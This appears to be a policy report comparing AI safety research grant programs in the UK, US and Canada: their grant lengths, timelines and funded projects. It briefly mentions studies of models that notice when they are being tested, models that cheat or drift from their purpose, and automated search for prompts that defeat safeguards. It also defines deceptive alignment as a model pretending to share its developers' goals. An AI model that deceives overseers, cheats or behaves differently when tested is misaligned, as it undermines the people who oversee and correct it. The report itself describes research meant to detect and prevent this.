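Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are working on optimizers, the procedures that adjust a model's parameters during training to reduce its errors. Standard optimizers work, but nobody can reliably predict which of many possible solutions they will reach. Silverstein and G. Bruno De Luca developed an alternative called Energy Conserving Descent.

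The idea comes from physics. A standard optimizer behaves roughly like a ball rolling down a hilly landscape with friction, where height is the loss. The ball eventually stops in some valley, and which valley depends on details of the route. Without friction the ball keeps its energy and goes on exploring. If its motion is chaotic enough, physicists can't predict the route but can predict how much time it spends in each region. In the simplest textbook case, with *n* parameters, total energy *E* and a potential *U(θ)* that rises with the loss, the share of time the ball spends near a point *θ* is proportional to

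*(E − U(θ))^((n − 2)/2)*

The exponent grows with the number of parameters, so even small differences in the potential matter. With 102 parameters and two regions of equal size where *E − U* is 1.0 and 0.9, the ball will spend nearly 200 times as long in the first. Energy Conserving Descent uses different equations but also gives a known probability distribution over outcomes.

The project will test the method at what AISI calls a meaningful scale. It also changes the attention blocks of transformers, the parts of a language model that relate words to one another. The project's title mentions "symmetry breaking", which suggests why. In a basic attention block, rotating two sets of internal numbers together doesn't affect the output. When energy is conserved, a symmetry like this creates another conserved quantity, which can keep the ball out of regions it should explore.

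Silverstein and Ganguli would first have to show that the formula predicts where real training runs end up. It may not, because runs may stop before the ball has explored enough, and training on small batches of data shifts the landscape at every step. They also hope to steer training toward complex, aligned solutions and away from simple, misaligned ones, which looks much harder. If two solutions have the same loss, the formula gives them the same weight per unit of space, so training is more likely to end at whichever takes up more space, which could easily be the simple one. To steer away from it, researchers would need a measurable difference between aligned and misaligned solutions that they could add to the potential.

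A new optimizer has an easier path to adoption than most theory. If it trained models as fast as standard optimizers do, companies would have a commercial reason to try it, whatever they thought about alignment. But they would want evidence from fairly large training runs, because a failed run at full scale is extremely expensive.

### The first papers

Two papers from the fall of 2026 credit the Alignment Project. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) came out in September, 13 to 14 months after the call opened. Midtraining is a stage between a model's general training on text and its final tuning. Developers can use it to teach a model how it should behave. OpenAI and Anthropic both published work on the subject in the first half of 2026, so the people most able to use the results were already interested.

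*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) followed in October. It is one of the agenda's more theoretical papers, but it also includes an implementation of its protocol and experiments. The researchers developed the theory themselves and used AI tools to write large portions of the code, which they then checked. If this becomes normal, researchers could prove a theorem and build a working prototype in one project instead of two, although a prototype is still some way from a company's training system.

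Both papers appeared sooner than is usual for academic research, but the Alignment Project doesn't deserve all the credit. NSF also funded the oversight paper, and ARIA gave some funding to one of its authors, Ron Rothblum. The midtraining paper also had a grant from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder. Either team may have started work before AISI's money arrived.

### Which projects developers could use soonest

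The UK AI Security Institute told applicants that its selection board had "no inclination" toward either immediate or longer-term impact and no preference between theory and experiments.

The awards provide a partial test. Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* describes two projects beyond the three above. Benjamin Van Roy is building a general mathematical model of how training could produce a dangerously misaligned system, and John Duchi leads a project on what data an AI needs to reflect people's honest preferences. Amii describes two more in Canada. Linglong Kong is testing whether continuous retraining can correct a model that has started to cheat or drift from its purpose, and Bei Jiang is adapting statistical methods from other fields to estimate failures too rare for ordinary tests to catch. The ELLIS Institute's work on whether models notice when they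 are being tested and the mechanism design post at King's College London bring the total to nine, or 11 if the two papers come from separate projects.

The table shows what a developer or evaluator could do with each project's main result if the project succeeds. "Now" means they could apply it to existing models with existing tools. "After engineering" means the result is a method somebody would still have to scale up or adapt. "Foundational" means further research has to come first.

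| Project | Main result if it succeeds | Usable |
|---|---|---|
| ELLIS Institute, test awareness | Evidence on whether models notice tests | Now |
| Alignment midtraining paper | Evidence on how well a training method holds up | Now |
| Jiang, rare failures | Better estimates of rare errors | Now |
| LawZero, Scientist AI | Data labeling method and a verifier | After engineering |
| Silverstein and Ganguli | More predictable optimizer | After engineering |
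| Kong, continuous retraining | Method for correcting drift | After engineering |
| Duchi, preferences | Guidance on what data to collect | After engineering |
| Rewinding paper | Oversight protocol with a prototype | After engineering |
| Bergemann and Morris | Theory of incentives for AIs | Foundational |
| Van Roy | Mathematical model of misalignment | Foundational |
| King's, mechanism design | Theory of incentives for AIs | Foundational |

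Some of these judgments are based on a sentence or two of description. Jiang's statistics may need engineering before evaluators can rely on them, and the Silverstein and Duchi projects could turn out to be foundational. Reclassifying all three projects would change the totals from three, five and three to two, four and five.

On either count, most of these projects need more work before anyone can use them, including all three that AISI picked as examples. So the board clearly did not insist on quick results, and it funded pure theory even though it required a path to use. It is harder to tell whether the board favored slow work, because AISI picked its examples to show variety, and universities may be keener to publicize ambitious projects than routine ones. With 49 projects unsorted, the share of the portfolio that developers could use right away might be anything from about 5% to 87%.

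## Three- and four-year grants in the United States

NSF opened its Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program (SLES) on February 27, 2023, more than two years before AISI opened the Alignment Project. OpenAI had released ChatGPT three months earlier and would release GPT-4 two weeks later. A learning-enabled system is any system with a machine learning component, such as a car that uses a neural network to recognize pedestrians, so the program covered far more than chatbots. Some SLES grants will run until September 2027.

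### Applying to SLES

NSF planned to spend $20 million, half in fiscal year 2023 (applications due May 26, 2023) and half in fiscal year 2024 (applications due January 16, 2024). Applicants could ask for a Foundation grant of up to $800,000 over at most three years, or a Synergy grant of up to $1.5 million over at most four. After each deadline, NSF expected to award up to five Foundation grants and four Synergy grants, which would cost $10 million if every team got the maximum.

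Researchers had 88 days to write a proposal before the first deadline. Every team had to write a full proposal, with a project description of up to 15 pages, because SLES had no short first stage like the Alignment Project's. NSF warned that it would return any proposal missing any of four required sections without review. An NSF program officer then read each remaining proposal, usually along with three to ten outside experts.

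NSF's six-month target for a decision runs from the deadline until a division director acts on the program officer's recommendation. It excludes the time spent writing the proposal beforehand and the contract work afterward. If NSF had taken the full six months, applicants at the first deadline would have heard by November 26, 2023, nine months after the call opened. Applicants at the second deadline might not have heard until July 16, 2024, more than 16 months after the call opened.

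Once a grant starts, its terms suit slow research better than AISI's do. NSF asks for a progress report once a year, whereas AISI pays monthly after checking milestones. NSF warns universities that they hire at their own risk before the grant is signed, so many teams will spend the first few months recruiting. But a team that needs four months to hire somebody loses a ninth of a three-year grant, compared with two thirds of a six-month one. A four-year grant also covers most of an American PhD, so a professor can take on a student for the project.

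### Who paid and who decided

SLES was a partnership between NSF and two philanthropic organizations, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and Good Ventures. Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, has long supplied most of the money for Open Philanthropy's grants. Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to NSF, which would distribute the money to researchers. If the $20 million includes this grant, philanthropists paid for a quarter of the program.

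NSF alone ran the review and chose the winners. The partners could observe the process and read the reviews with the reviewers' names removed, and NSF later shares information from the grantees' progress reports with them. The partners' employees could not take part in any proposal, even as unpaid collaborators.

Because there was a single decision-maker, applicants didn't have to guess which funder's preferred grant length would apply to them, unlike applicants to the Alignment Project. But the arrangement left the philanthropists with little influence over where their money went. Open Philanthropy lists its grant under potential risks from advanced AI, though most of the first winners work on robots, vehicles and power grids.

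### What would count as success

Unlike AISI, NSF included a test of success in its call for proposals. The program succeeds if developers of future learning-enabled systems can explain informally why a system is safe to deploy in unpredictable environments and support that explanation with rigorous evidence that the system meets a precise safety specification.

An invented example shows why the second part is hard. A company wants to show that its warehouse robot hits a person less than once in a million hours of operation. If the true rate were *p* per hour, the chance of *n* hours without a hit would be *(1 − p)^n*. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a million, the company needs

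*(1 − 0.000001)^n ≤ 0.05*

which works out at about three million hours without a single hit. A hundred robots running day and night would take almost three and a half years, and a major software update could force the company to start again.

Analysis can shorten this. Engineers might prove that the robot can't hit anybody as long as its brakes work and its cameras detect people within a certain distance. A monitor could then stop the robot whenever either assumption fails. NSF wanted evidence of this kind. Each team had to state in plain English what safety meant for its system, list its assumptions about the environment, and say how it would check the claim. Synergy teams also had to experiment on an actual system. NSF did not require proofs covering every possible input, which it said "may be difficult, if not impossible".

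NSF gave no date by which developers should be able to do all this. The test depends on what developers do with the results, so it can't be met when the grants end. The longest grants from the first round end 55 months after the call opened. If a manufacturer then needed two years to build the methods into a product, the payoff horizon would be about six and a half years, ending in fall 2029. The two years are an assumption. Some results could be useful much sooner, such as new stress tests that a carmaker could run on its existing software as soon as researchers released them.

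The program's scope also affected its time horizon. NSF excluded projects that would improve safety only as a side effect of better performance, such as higher accuracy on standard tasks. It also excluded research on securing systems against adversaries, perhaps just because NSF has other programs for computer security. That ruled out work on jailbreaks, prompts that trick a chatbot into ignoring its safeguards, although these were among the most visible failures of the AI systems in use in 2023.

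The exclusion probably steered researchers toward questions that stay relevant longer, because attacks and defenses go out of date quickly. It also limited how useful their answers would be for chatbots. A guarantee that assumes nobody is trying to break the system may be good enough for a machine in a locked factory, but it is much weaker for a product with millions of users, because some of them will try to break it.

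Alignment researchers could still apply. NSF's list of undesirable behaviors included "competently achieving unintended objectives", which fairly describes misalignment, and NSF also invited proposals on methods for inspecting the internal logic of trained models. But most of the researchers who won grants had other interests.

### The first 11 awards

NSF (2023) announced the first awards on October 31, 2023. The 11 projects, two more than planned, shared $10.9 million, or just under $1 million each. The table is based on the short summaries that NSF published with the announcement.

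| Universities | Subject | Main application |
|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin–Madison | Detecting data unlike the training data | General |
| Princeton | A monitor that steps in to keep a robot safe | Home robots, self-driving cars |
| Virginia Tech, UC Berkeley | Safety during rare events | Power systems |
| Michigan, Arizona State, Ohio State | Reinforcement learning that takes account of risk | General |
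| Pennsylvania | Reinforcement learning with precise guarantees | Robots |
| Harvard | Checks and fail-safes with theoretical backing | Generative AI |
| Illinois, South Carolina | Adapting to unexpected changes and obstacles | Autonomous systems |
| Pennsylvania, UC Berkeley | Balancing safety against the need to collect data | Robots |
| Virginia | Stress tests with rare but realistic scenarios | Self-driving cars |
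| Nebraska, Augusta | Yes-or-no and numerical safety assessments | Autonomous vehicles |
| UCLA, Illinois | Verifying and enforcing limits on what AI generates | Generative AI |

Seven of the 11 are mainly about physical machines and infrastructure, two are about generative AI, and two develop general methods.

This fits the winners' backgrounds. *Science of Safe AI* (Alur, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025) reports that most SLES investigators come from control theory, formal methods (the mathematical checking of software and hardware) or the study of cyber-physical systems, in which software controls machinery. Researchers in these fields had worked on the safety of aircraft and cars for decades, so they could readily write the kind of proposal NSF had asked for.

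Michael Littman, who directed the NSF division for information and intelligent systems, made similar comparisons when he described the program to Federal News Network. NSF wanted to apply what engineers had learned from bridges and airplanes to software, and to keep a system safe as it keeps adapting to new data. The second goal goes beyond traditional engineering, because a bridge's design doesn't change after it opens.

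The method in the Michigan, Arizona State and Ohio State project, distributional reinforcement learning, isn't tied to one machine. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward, usually on average. Suppose one action always earns 10 points, while another earns 11 points 99% of the time and loses 89 points the other 1%. Both average 10, so a system that looks only at averages rates them equally, even if the loss stands for a crash. Distributional reinforcement learning tracks the whole range of outcomes, so engineers can have the system avoid actions whose worst 1% of outcomes are disastrous. Developers also use reinforcement learning to train language models, and the idea might carry over, but somebody would first have to define what counts as a disaster.

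### From the call to the end of the grants

NSF also made awards for proposals submitted by the second deadline. CPS-VO, a website for researchers on cyber-physical systems, lists two of them, both of which continue the first round's emphasis on machines. A team at Purdue is developing ways to test and repair the software of autonomous vehicles in near-collisions. These vehicles have separate modules for tasks such as seeing and planning, so when a vehicle brakes too late, engineers have to find out which module was at fault. Georgia Tech received the other award. CPS-VO's *Improving Safety by Synthesizing Interacting Model-based and Model-free Learning Approaches* describes a plan to combine controllers that rely on a model of a system's behavior with controllers that learn without one.

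The next table adds two first-round awards, with dates from Arizona State University's *Safe Distributional-Reinforcement-Learning-Enabled Systems* and Augusta University's *Foundations of Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Assessment of Learning-enabled Systems*.

| Award | Start | Planned end | Months from call to start | Months from call to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona State and partners (Synergy) | October 1, 2023 | September 30, 2027 | 7 | 55 |
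| Augusta and Nebraska (Foundation) | December 1, 2023 | November 30, 2026 | 9 | 45 |
| Purdue | October 1, 2024 | September 30, 2027 | 19 | 55 |
| Georgia Tech | October 1, 2024 | September 30, 2027 | 19 | 55 |

The Arizona State award started about four months after its deadline, within NSF's six-month target. That was about seven months after the call opened, and the King's College London project in the Alignment Project seems to have waited about as long, although AISI had planned to be much faster. NSF's second-round awards took longer, at eight and a half months from the deadline alone.

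Announcement dates are a poor guide to when work begins. NSF announced all 11 projects on the same day, a month after the Arizona State award started and a month before the Augusta award did.

The two countries' programs differ mostly in the length of their grants. Arizona State's share of its award is $750,000 over four years, and Augusta's is $270,913 over three, or about $90,000 a year, which might pay for a PhD student and some of a professor's time. AISI's largest grants are bigger and shorter, so they suit a team that can put many people on a problem at once. NSF's terms would be much easier for a small group that works on one problem for years.

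Some awards may last longer than planned. A full no-cost extension would take the longest SLES grants to September 2028, 67 months after the call. One half of the Augusta and Nebraska project may also have moved to another university. FindGrants, a commercial website that advertises funding, lists the project's text under a newer NSF award number, and NSF issues a new number when a grant moves with its lead researcher. The listing gives a sum of up to $400,000 and a date of July 31, 2027. If that is the new end date, that half will finish eight months later than planned. But the website presents the grant as money that readers can apply for, so its details aren't very reliable.

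If the grant did move, NSF was more flexible than AISI, which would have ended the grant. It is unclear whether any SLES award was among the many grants NSF terminated in 2025. Arizona State and Augusta list their awards as active, but universities don't always update their award pages promptly.

### What the projects have produced

The Augusta and Nebraska project is about verification, which means proving that a neural network will behave as specified. The team planned a new specification language, based on temporal logic, in which engineers can write rules about timing, such as "the car always begins to brake within half a second of detecting an obstacle". The team's methods would then give a yes or no answer and a number for how safe the system is. It planned to test them on small self-driving cars and in a simulator.

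In March 2025, 15 months into the grant, *Foundations of Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Assessment of Learning-enabled Systems* (Xiang, 2025) reported work on small networks and on compressing larger ones. Networks are kept small because verification gets harder very quickly as they grow. Many networks are made of units that are either on or off for a given input, and 300 such units have 2^300, or about 10^90, possible combinations of on and off states. Verification tools can rule out huge numbers of these combinations at once, but not always enough. A popular test case is ACAS Xu, a family of networks with only 300 units each, designed to prevent midair collisions between drones and other aircraft.

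Language models have millions of units, so this research did not apply directly to the AI systems that most people were using in 2025. Compressing a model might help, but a proof about the compressed network holds for the original only if someone also proves that the two behave alike. The work is more relevant to the small networks inside machines, and the machines' manufacturers could use better tools soon after the team releases them.

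The University of Pennsylvania won two of the first 11 awards. One project, which the university's robotics center, the GRASP Laboratory, calls SpecsRL, trains robots to follow logical specifications. The word "conformal" in its full title refers to a way of attaching a guarantee to a network's predictions. For example, engineers might measure a robot's error in judging distances 99 times and rank the errors from smallest to largest. If the next case is like the earlier ones, there is at least a 95% chance that the robot's error will be no larger than the 95th in the ranking.

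This works for any network, whatever is inside it, so it should stay useful as networks change. A company that replaces its network only has to repeat the measurements. But a 95% guarantee is weak for a robot that works near people, and a guarantee of 99.9999% would take about a million measurements. Alur and colleagues also warn that probabilistic guarantees are brittle when conditions change and can miss rare events.

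In the other Penn project, Nikolai Matni and his colleagues are trying to find out which data are most useful for learning about safety. Matni gave GRASP Laboratory the example of a four-legged robot that spends most of its time walking on flat ground. The robot collects a lot of data, but much of it may do little to help it learn to avoid falling. If researchers could identify the useful data beforehand, companies could learn more from less data. The same question applies to driverless cars, which rarely encounter the situations their makers worry about most.

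Harvard's award, "A Theoretical Lens on Generative AI Safety: Near and Long Term", is the closest to what AISI later funded. The researchers set out to develop mathematically rigorous ways of deploying AI systems, with assurances that the systems won't stray from their intended behavior. NSF mentioned ChatGPT as an example of the technology, and no other project summary named a commercial product. So the award was at least intended to address systems then in use. It is unclear what the researchers have published under the award.

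The plan was promising on timing because Harvard's checks and fail-safes would be part of how a company deploys a model. The company might be able to add them without retraining the model, and could keep them when it moved to the next one. A theory that depended on the details of the 2023 models would have been much less useful by the time the grant ended.

### Two years into the program

The clearest evidence on the program as a whole comes from a one-day workshop at Penn on February 26, 2025, almost exactly two years after the call. According to the ASSET Center's *NSF Workshop on the Science of Safe AI*, the workshop was also the grantees' regular meeting and was meant to broaden SLES's scope. The organizers therefore also invited specialists in machine learning theory and language models.

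Alur and colleagues' summary of the discussions is relevant to NSF's test of success. Developers need a precise specification before they can show that a system meets it. The participants could easily give one for some machines, for example that a small drone must not hit the ceiling. They had no agreed definition of safety for AI in general, and they thought the definition depended on context. Water spilled by a robot is a nuisance in a laboratory but could be dangerous in the home of someone who needs care.

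The evidence was also incomplete. Testing gives no formal guarantee, and formal verification, which does, struggles with large systems and with properties that have no mathematical definition, such as whether an answer is misleading. Monitors can check a system while it runs, but often there is no known right answer to compare its output with. Researchers found it difficult to prove strong limits on the behavior of language models. The participants also worried that designing for exaggerated worst cases could make a system so cautious that it became less safe.

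After two years, it was too early to call the program a failure, because the second group of grants had started less than five months earlier. The participants described the main problems as unsolved and in need of "long-term research". They argued that governments should fund this research because companies find it hard to make money from safety. Many of them would benefit from such funding, so their view isn't impartial, but their account of the technical problems gives little reason to expect quick results.

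By then the subject had also moved away from the original call. One of the four working groups discussed attacks and defenses, which NSF had excluded in 2023. Its members were interested in attacks on AI agents and in models that reason at length before answering, such as DeepSeek-R1, which had been released only a month earlier. The grantees could adjust their projects to some extent, but they had written their proposals when such systems barely existed.

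Low attendance by AI developers may be another source of delay. Nearly all the participants worked at universities or for the government. The only companies represented were IBM and Galois, a software research firm, and nobody came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Companies had also been unable to apply for SLES grants. Researchers can reach developers in other ways, such as by posting papers or sending students to work for them. But if the program's success depends on what developers do, it would have helped to have more of them attend.

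At least for cars, aircraft and medical devices, regulators can demand the evidence. They and standards bodies are already writing guidance on AI in these fields. A manufacturer that has to convince a regulator has a strong reason to use a better verification method, but the regulator must first accept the method.

### Institutes, DARPA and the AI Action Plan

NSF has archived the program. The workshop participants wanted an interdisciplinary research program focused on AI safety, which would have been a natural successor. Grantees who want to continue can apply to NSF's permanent programs. Littman mentioned Robust Intelligence, which funds research on the powers and limits of the core algorithms in AI. Safety projects there have to compete with proposals for all other kinds of research on those algorithms.

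NSF also funds national AI research institutes, which get longer awards. The Kempner Institute's *Kakade to Co-Lead Autonomous Decision Research at New NSF AI Institute* describes one led by Carnegie Mellon University, where AI researchers and social scientists work together to improve decisions in areas such as disaster response and public health. NSF committed $20 million to it over five years, as much as it planned to spend on all of SLES. An institute of that size can drop a project that isn't working and move its people to another, which a team with a single small grant can't easily do. But the Carnegie Mellon institute studies decision-making, and only part of its work concerns trust in AI.

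The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, by contrast usually divides a program into phases and decides after each one which teams should continue. Its Assured Autonomy program, announced in 2017, dealt with the safety of vehicles that use machine learning and lasted about four years. A team in such a program keeps its funding for the whole program only if it can show progress at every stage. This gets working tools to users sooner, but it would be a risky way to fund work on a theorem, because there may be nothing to show until the proof is finished.

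In July 2025 the White House proposed another DARPA program in its AI Action Plan, with NSF and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation as partners. It would cover interpretability, methods for controlling AI systems, and robustness against adversaries. The plan gave no budget or start date, and it is unclear what has come of the proposal. Even if DARPA had opened a call for proposals that October and taken seven months, as NSF did, to start the first award, the funded work would not have begun until May 2026.

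## Grants in Canada, the European Union and the Asia-Pacific

Canada's main program for AI safety research runs for more than four years, but most of its grants last one or two years. NSF, by contrast, made new SLES awards in only two fiscal years but gave researchers three or four years to spend them. Canada's grants are also small. A typical award of 100,000 Canadian dollars was worth a little over £50,000 in 2025, close to the smallest grant that AISI offered in the Alignment Project.

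### How federal money reaches researchers

The Canadian government launched its AI Safety Institute in November 2024 within Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, the federal industry ministry, with $50 million over five years. The institute has no regulatory power. The ministry's *Question Period Note* (2025), a briefing for the minister, describes two routes for the institute's research. The National Research Council, the government's research organization, runs projects on subjects the government chooses, such as deepfake detection and the risks of autonomous AI agents. Researchers with their own ideas apply to CIFAR, a Toronto nonprofit that also runs much of Canada's national AI research strategy.

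Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada lists a $27 million agreement for CIFAR's part, the same amount as in press reports. The agreement began on November 8, 2024 and ends on March 31, 2029, the last day of a Canadian fiscal year. The ministry expects it to produce new knowledge, collaboration between universities and companies, and information that policymakers can use, and to train and retain skilled people. The ministry's record includes no date for any of these results other than the end of the agreement.

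The training goal makes it harder to say how long a grant takes to pay off. A young researcher might spend a year on a safety project that fails, then do important safety work in 2032 that she would not have done otherwise. AISI, by contrast, did not pay for training in the Alignment Project.

Professors Catherine Régis of the Université de Montréal and Nicolas Papernot of the University of Toronto direct the program, with advice from a council of experts. One agreement covers the whole period, so CIFAR can change the subject and terms of its grants between calls. CIFAR took part in five calls between January 2025 and April 2026, including the one for the Alignment Project.

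### Catalyst Projects

CIFAR's smallest grants are for new and risky ideas. When the first call opened on January 30, 2025, CIFAR planned to fund up to six projects with up to $100,000 each (Hemmadi, 2025, *Major report warns that rapid AI advances are upping the tech’s risks*). Researchers had four weeks to apply. On June 4, 18 weeks after the call opened, CIFAR announced ten winners. Each grant provides $100,000 for one year to support up to two postdoctoral researchers (Brooks, 2025, *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program*).

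CIFAR was quicker than the Alignment Project, which took 29 weeks to announce its winners. But CIFAR's job was much easier, because it ran a national call, made small grants and had no other funders to consult.

CIFAR's second call, *Catalyst Projects on Sociotechnical Considerations in AI Safety*, offered up to $70,000 a year for up to two years. A team could get 40% more in total than in the first round, but 30% less in any one year. The lead researcher had to be an expert in the social sciences or humanities. The call opened on October 3, 2025 and closed six weeks later. Projects had to start before March 31, 2026, so the longest possible time from the call's opening to an award was just under six months.

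CIFAR again planned to fund up to six projects and funded more. *CIFAR awards over $1M to support sociotechnical challenges in AI safety* (Davidson, 2026) lists eight, which CIFAR announced three days before the latest start date. The grants total over $1 million, and eight at the two-year maximum would cost $1.12 million, so most of the teams probably asked for both years.

Some of the conditions in the second call suit slow work better than AISI's do. Teams report after the first year and again at the end, instead of every month, and they may spend the money on students, trainees and recruitment. But potential societal impact counts for 35% of the score and originality and significance for 25%, so a proposal with no obvious use outside its field is at a disadvantage. Computing can take up at most 20% of a project's costs, or $14,000 a year. This is plenty for a survey but would cover little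 of an experiment that required training large models.

### Solution Networks

The program's largest grants go to teams of up to six people who build something for a particular group of users. CIFAR opened the first call for these Solution Networks on March 4, 2025, and closed it on April 15. It announced two winners on November 19, more than eight months after the call opened. Each will receive $700,000 over two years (Brooks, 2025, *CIFAR launches new AI safety Networks to address synthetic evidence*). Earlier in 2025, CIFAR had described grants of up to $700,000 over two or three years.

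One network is building a free tool to help courts recognize fake evidence and documents written by chatbots. Co-director Maura Grossman wants the tool to show users when a result is uncertain, because many of them won't have a lawyer. She argues that even an imperfect tool would help a court that can't afford an expert. The other network works on Nigerian Pidgin, which more than 140 million people speak. Language models trained mostly on standard English often misclassify Pidgin as offensive, which can lead websites to censor its speakers. The team will produce the first tests for this bias, along with tools to reduce it.

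Both projects could be put to use soon after they finish. Courts can adopt a free tool without any AI company's cooperation, and a company can run a new test on its existing models within days. But the court tool will need constant maintenance, and a two-year grant pays only for building it. If the team finishes in November 2027, the tool will have to recognize fakes from the image and video generators in use then, not those of 2025.

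It is less clear how much of the $700,000 goes into building anything. CIFAR publishes a breakdown for its Solution Networks outside AI safety. Each of two co-directors receives $60,000 a year, each of up to four other members receives $25,000, and the team gets up to $60,000 a year for the direct costs of its solution. A full team would therefore get $280,000 a year, with less than a quarter for direct costs. Each safety network receives $350,000 a year, so its budget must differ somewhat, but if the proportions are similar, it has about $75,000 a year for direct costs.

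Before the first call, Hemmadi described the networks as a way to work on longer-term problems, such as how developers, users and regulators could share information about flaws in AI systems. Neither winner works on that. The rules for the next call were stricter still, according to Memorial University's notice to its researchers, *CAISI Research Program at CIFAR* (2026). Teams had until April 21, 2026 to propose a network on synthetic content or on AI safety in the Global South. CIFAR would not consider proposals that were purely technical or mainly meant to advance a field of study.

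CIFAR's largest grants go to the most applied projects, while exploratory research gets less money and, in the first Catalyst round, less time. This is odd if award length is meant to match how long the work takes. A team that knows what it wants to build can plan a one-year project fairly easily, but a team investigating an open question often can't say whether it needs one year or four. CIFAR may be limiting how much it spends on uncertain ideas, which makes sense if the best of them can get more money later.

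### Four awards from the Alignment Project

Canada joined the Alignment Project in July 2025, committing $1 million. The four Canadian awards are each worth $165,000 for one year and may be extended for a second (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*). Two of them fund Linglong Kong's project on continuous retraining and Bei Jiang's on rare failures.

The other two are more theoretical. Zhijing Jin at the University of Toronto is using game theory to look for provable limits on misbehavior when several AI agents work together. Yonatan Kahn, also at Toronto, proposes to test theories of how models learn by training models on simulated particle physics. Researchers choose the physical parameters of the simulation, so they can check whether a model has found them. They can't easily run a similar check with ordinary web text, because nobody knows exactly what process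 produced it. Developers wouldn't use this work directly, but it could help other researchers discard bad theories sooner.

Four awards of $165,000 total $660,000, leaving $340,000 of the original commitment, enough to fund a full second year for two of the teams. CIFAR may add money, or it may intend to extend only the best projects. For now, none of the four teams can safely promise anyone a two-year job.

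### Did the program put existential risk aside?

In a February 2025 webinar, Papernot and Régis said the program would begin with known and emerging risks rather than the possible longer-term risk that AI much more intelligent than people could threaten humanity's survival (Lowey, 2025, *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers*). Near-term risks included deepfakes, misinformation, bias and threats to privacy. Their reasoning was partly economic. Régis argued that people won't adopt AI if they don't think it is safe, and Papernot called safety a prerequisite for adoption.

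The directors' stated focus was narrower than the program's original description. On its program page, CIFAR promised to address both short- and long-term risks of the most advanced systems. The two statements are compatible because the directors were talking about where they would start.

By the end of March 2026 CIFAR had announced 24 projects. The table counts those that are mainly about alignment, judging by CIFAR's short descriptions.

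| Awards | Announced | Projects | Mainly about alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catalyst Projects, first round | June 2025 | 10 | 3 |
| Solution Networks | November 2025 | 2 | 0 |
| Alignment Project awards | February 2026 | 4 | 4 |
| Catalyst Projects, second round | March 2026 | 8 | 2 |
| Total | | 24 | 9 |

The three first-round projects are Yoshua Bengio's on a system that would monitor AI agents, Gillian Hadfield's on teaching agents to reason about human norms through debate, and Sheila McIlraith's on turning written instructions, such as a training manual, into formal rules for agents. The two second-round projects are on letting communities vote on how a model should behave and on improving models' understanding of social context.

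Three other projects are borderline. Gauthier Gidel is automating the search for prompts that defeat a model's safeguards, and Jackie Cheung and Jin Guo are studying how programmers can keep control of AI that writes code. Michael Inzlicht is studying chatbots whose apparent sympathy makes patients and doctors trust them too much. His project uses the term "deceptive alignment", which alignment researchers usually reserve for a model that only pretends to share its developers' goals. Counting all three as alignment would raise the total from nine to 12.

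The directors did roughly what they said they would. Most of the projects concern harms that were already happening or easy to foresee, such as foreign interference in politics, accidents in automated chemistry labs and chatbots that change people's political opinions. None of the 24 descriptions mentions human extinction. The share of alignment projects rose from three of 12 in 2025 to six of 12 in early 2026, but there would have been little sign of a shift without the Alignment Project, a British call that funded only alignment work and accounted for four of those six.

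The directors' distinction is about when a harm might occur, not when research pays off. A study of how chatbots influence voters deals with a current risk but might not affect any company's product for years. Bengio's monitor is relevant to systems much more capable than today's, but if it works, companies could use it on their current agents first. Focusing on present risks therefore doesn't guarantee that research will pay off soon, but it does make success easier to recognize, because a team can test its solution on a harm that already exists.

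### What a one-year grant allows

Short grants let CIFAR try many ideas cheaply. It can fund seven one-year Catalyst Projects for the price of one Solution Network, and if five fail, it loses $500,000. They also let it change direction, as it did when it reserved its second Catalyst call for projects led by social scientists and humanists. AI is changing so fast that a funder that committed all $27 million in early 2025 would probably have regretted some of its choices by 2026.

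One-year grants are poorly suited to hiring postdocs. A postdoc who arrives four months into the grant has only eight months of funding left, and because universities often fill jobs many months in advance, he has to start applying for his next position almost immediately. The budget is also tight, since a $100,000 grant that supports two postdocs provides at most $50,000 for each, including benefits, and less if the team buys anything else.

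These problems are smaller for professors who have other funding and can hire someone they already know, and CIFAR mostly chose such people at first. All ten projects in the first Catalyst round include at least one Canada CIFAR AI Chair, a position for leading AI researchers that comes with its own funding. A chair can keep a postdoc on after the grant ends, but a newly hired professor might not be able to. CIFAR needs new professors too if it wants a larger research community. Only two of the eight projects in the second round list a chair, which may be one reason for the longer grants.

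Some research needs more than a year. Semra Sevi and Can Mekik, for example, plan to survey the same voters several times to learn whether a chatbot becomes more persuasive when people talk to it repeatedly. In a one-year project, they would have to design the experiment, get ethics approval, recruit participants, run every wave and analyze the results, and they could learn little about effects that take longer than a few months to appear. Two years gives them a reasonable chance of detecting those effects.

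The more serious difficulty is what happens after a good first year. If the first Catalyst teams started work around the time of the announcement, their grants ended in about June 2026. CIFAR's later calls offered most of them no obvious next step:

- The second Catalyst call required a lead researcher from the social sciences or humanities.
- The 2026 call for Solution Networks ruled out purely technical projects.
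- The Alignment Project took applications only until September 10, 2025, about three months after the first Catalyst winners were announced, when they would have had few results to show.

Individual researchers have moved between CIFAR's grants. Ebrahim Bagheri won a Catalyst grant in June 2025 to protect the databases behind search engines from false information, and by November he was co-director of the network on fake evidence in courts. But the network is a different project, and he joined it too soon for the appointment to have depended on the first project's results. Reserving money for second-year extensions, which CIFAR has offered only to its four Alignment Project teams, would be a simple improvement.

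### The end date of the agreement

The agreement with the ministry also limits the length of later grants. If CIFAR can spend the money only until March 31, 2029, a two-year project has to start by April 1, 2027. The second Catalyst round took nearly six months from call to start, so a similar round of two-year grants would have had to open by early October 2026. Solution Networks took more than eight months, so a similar call would have had to open by mid-July 2026. Calls that open in 2027 or 2028 can offer only shorter grants, unless the government extends the agreement.

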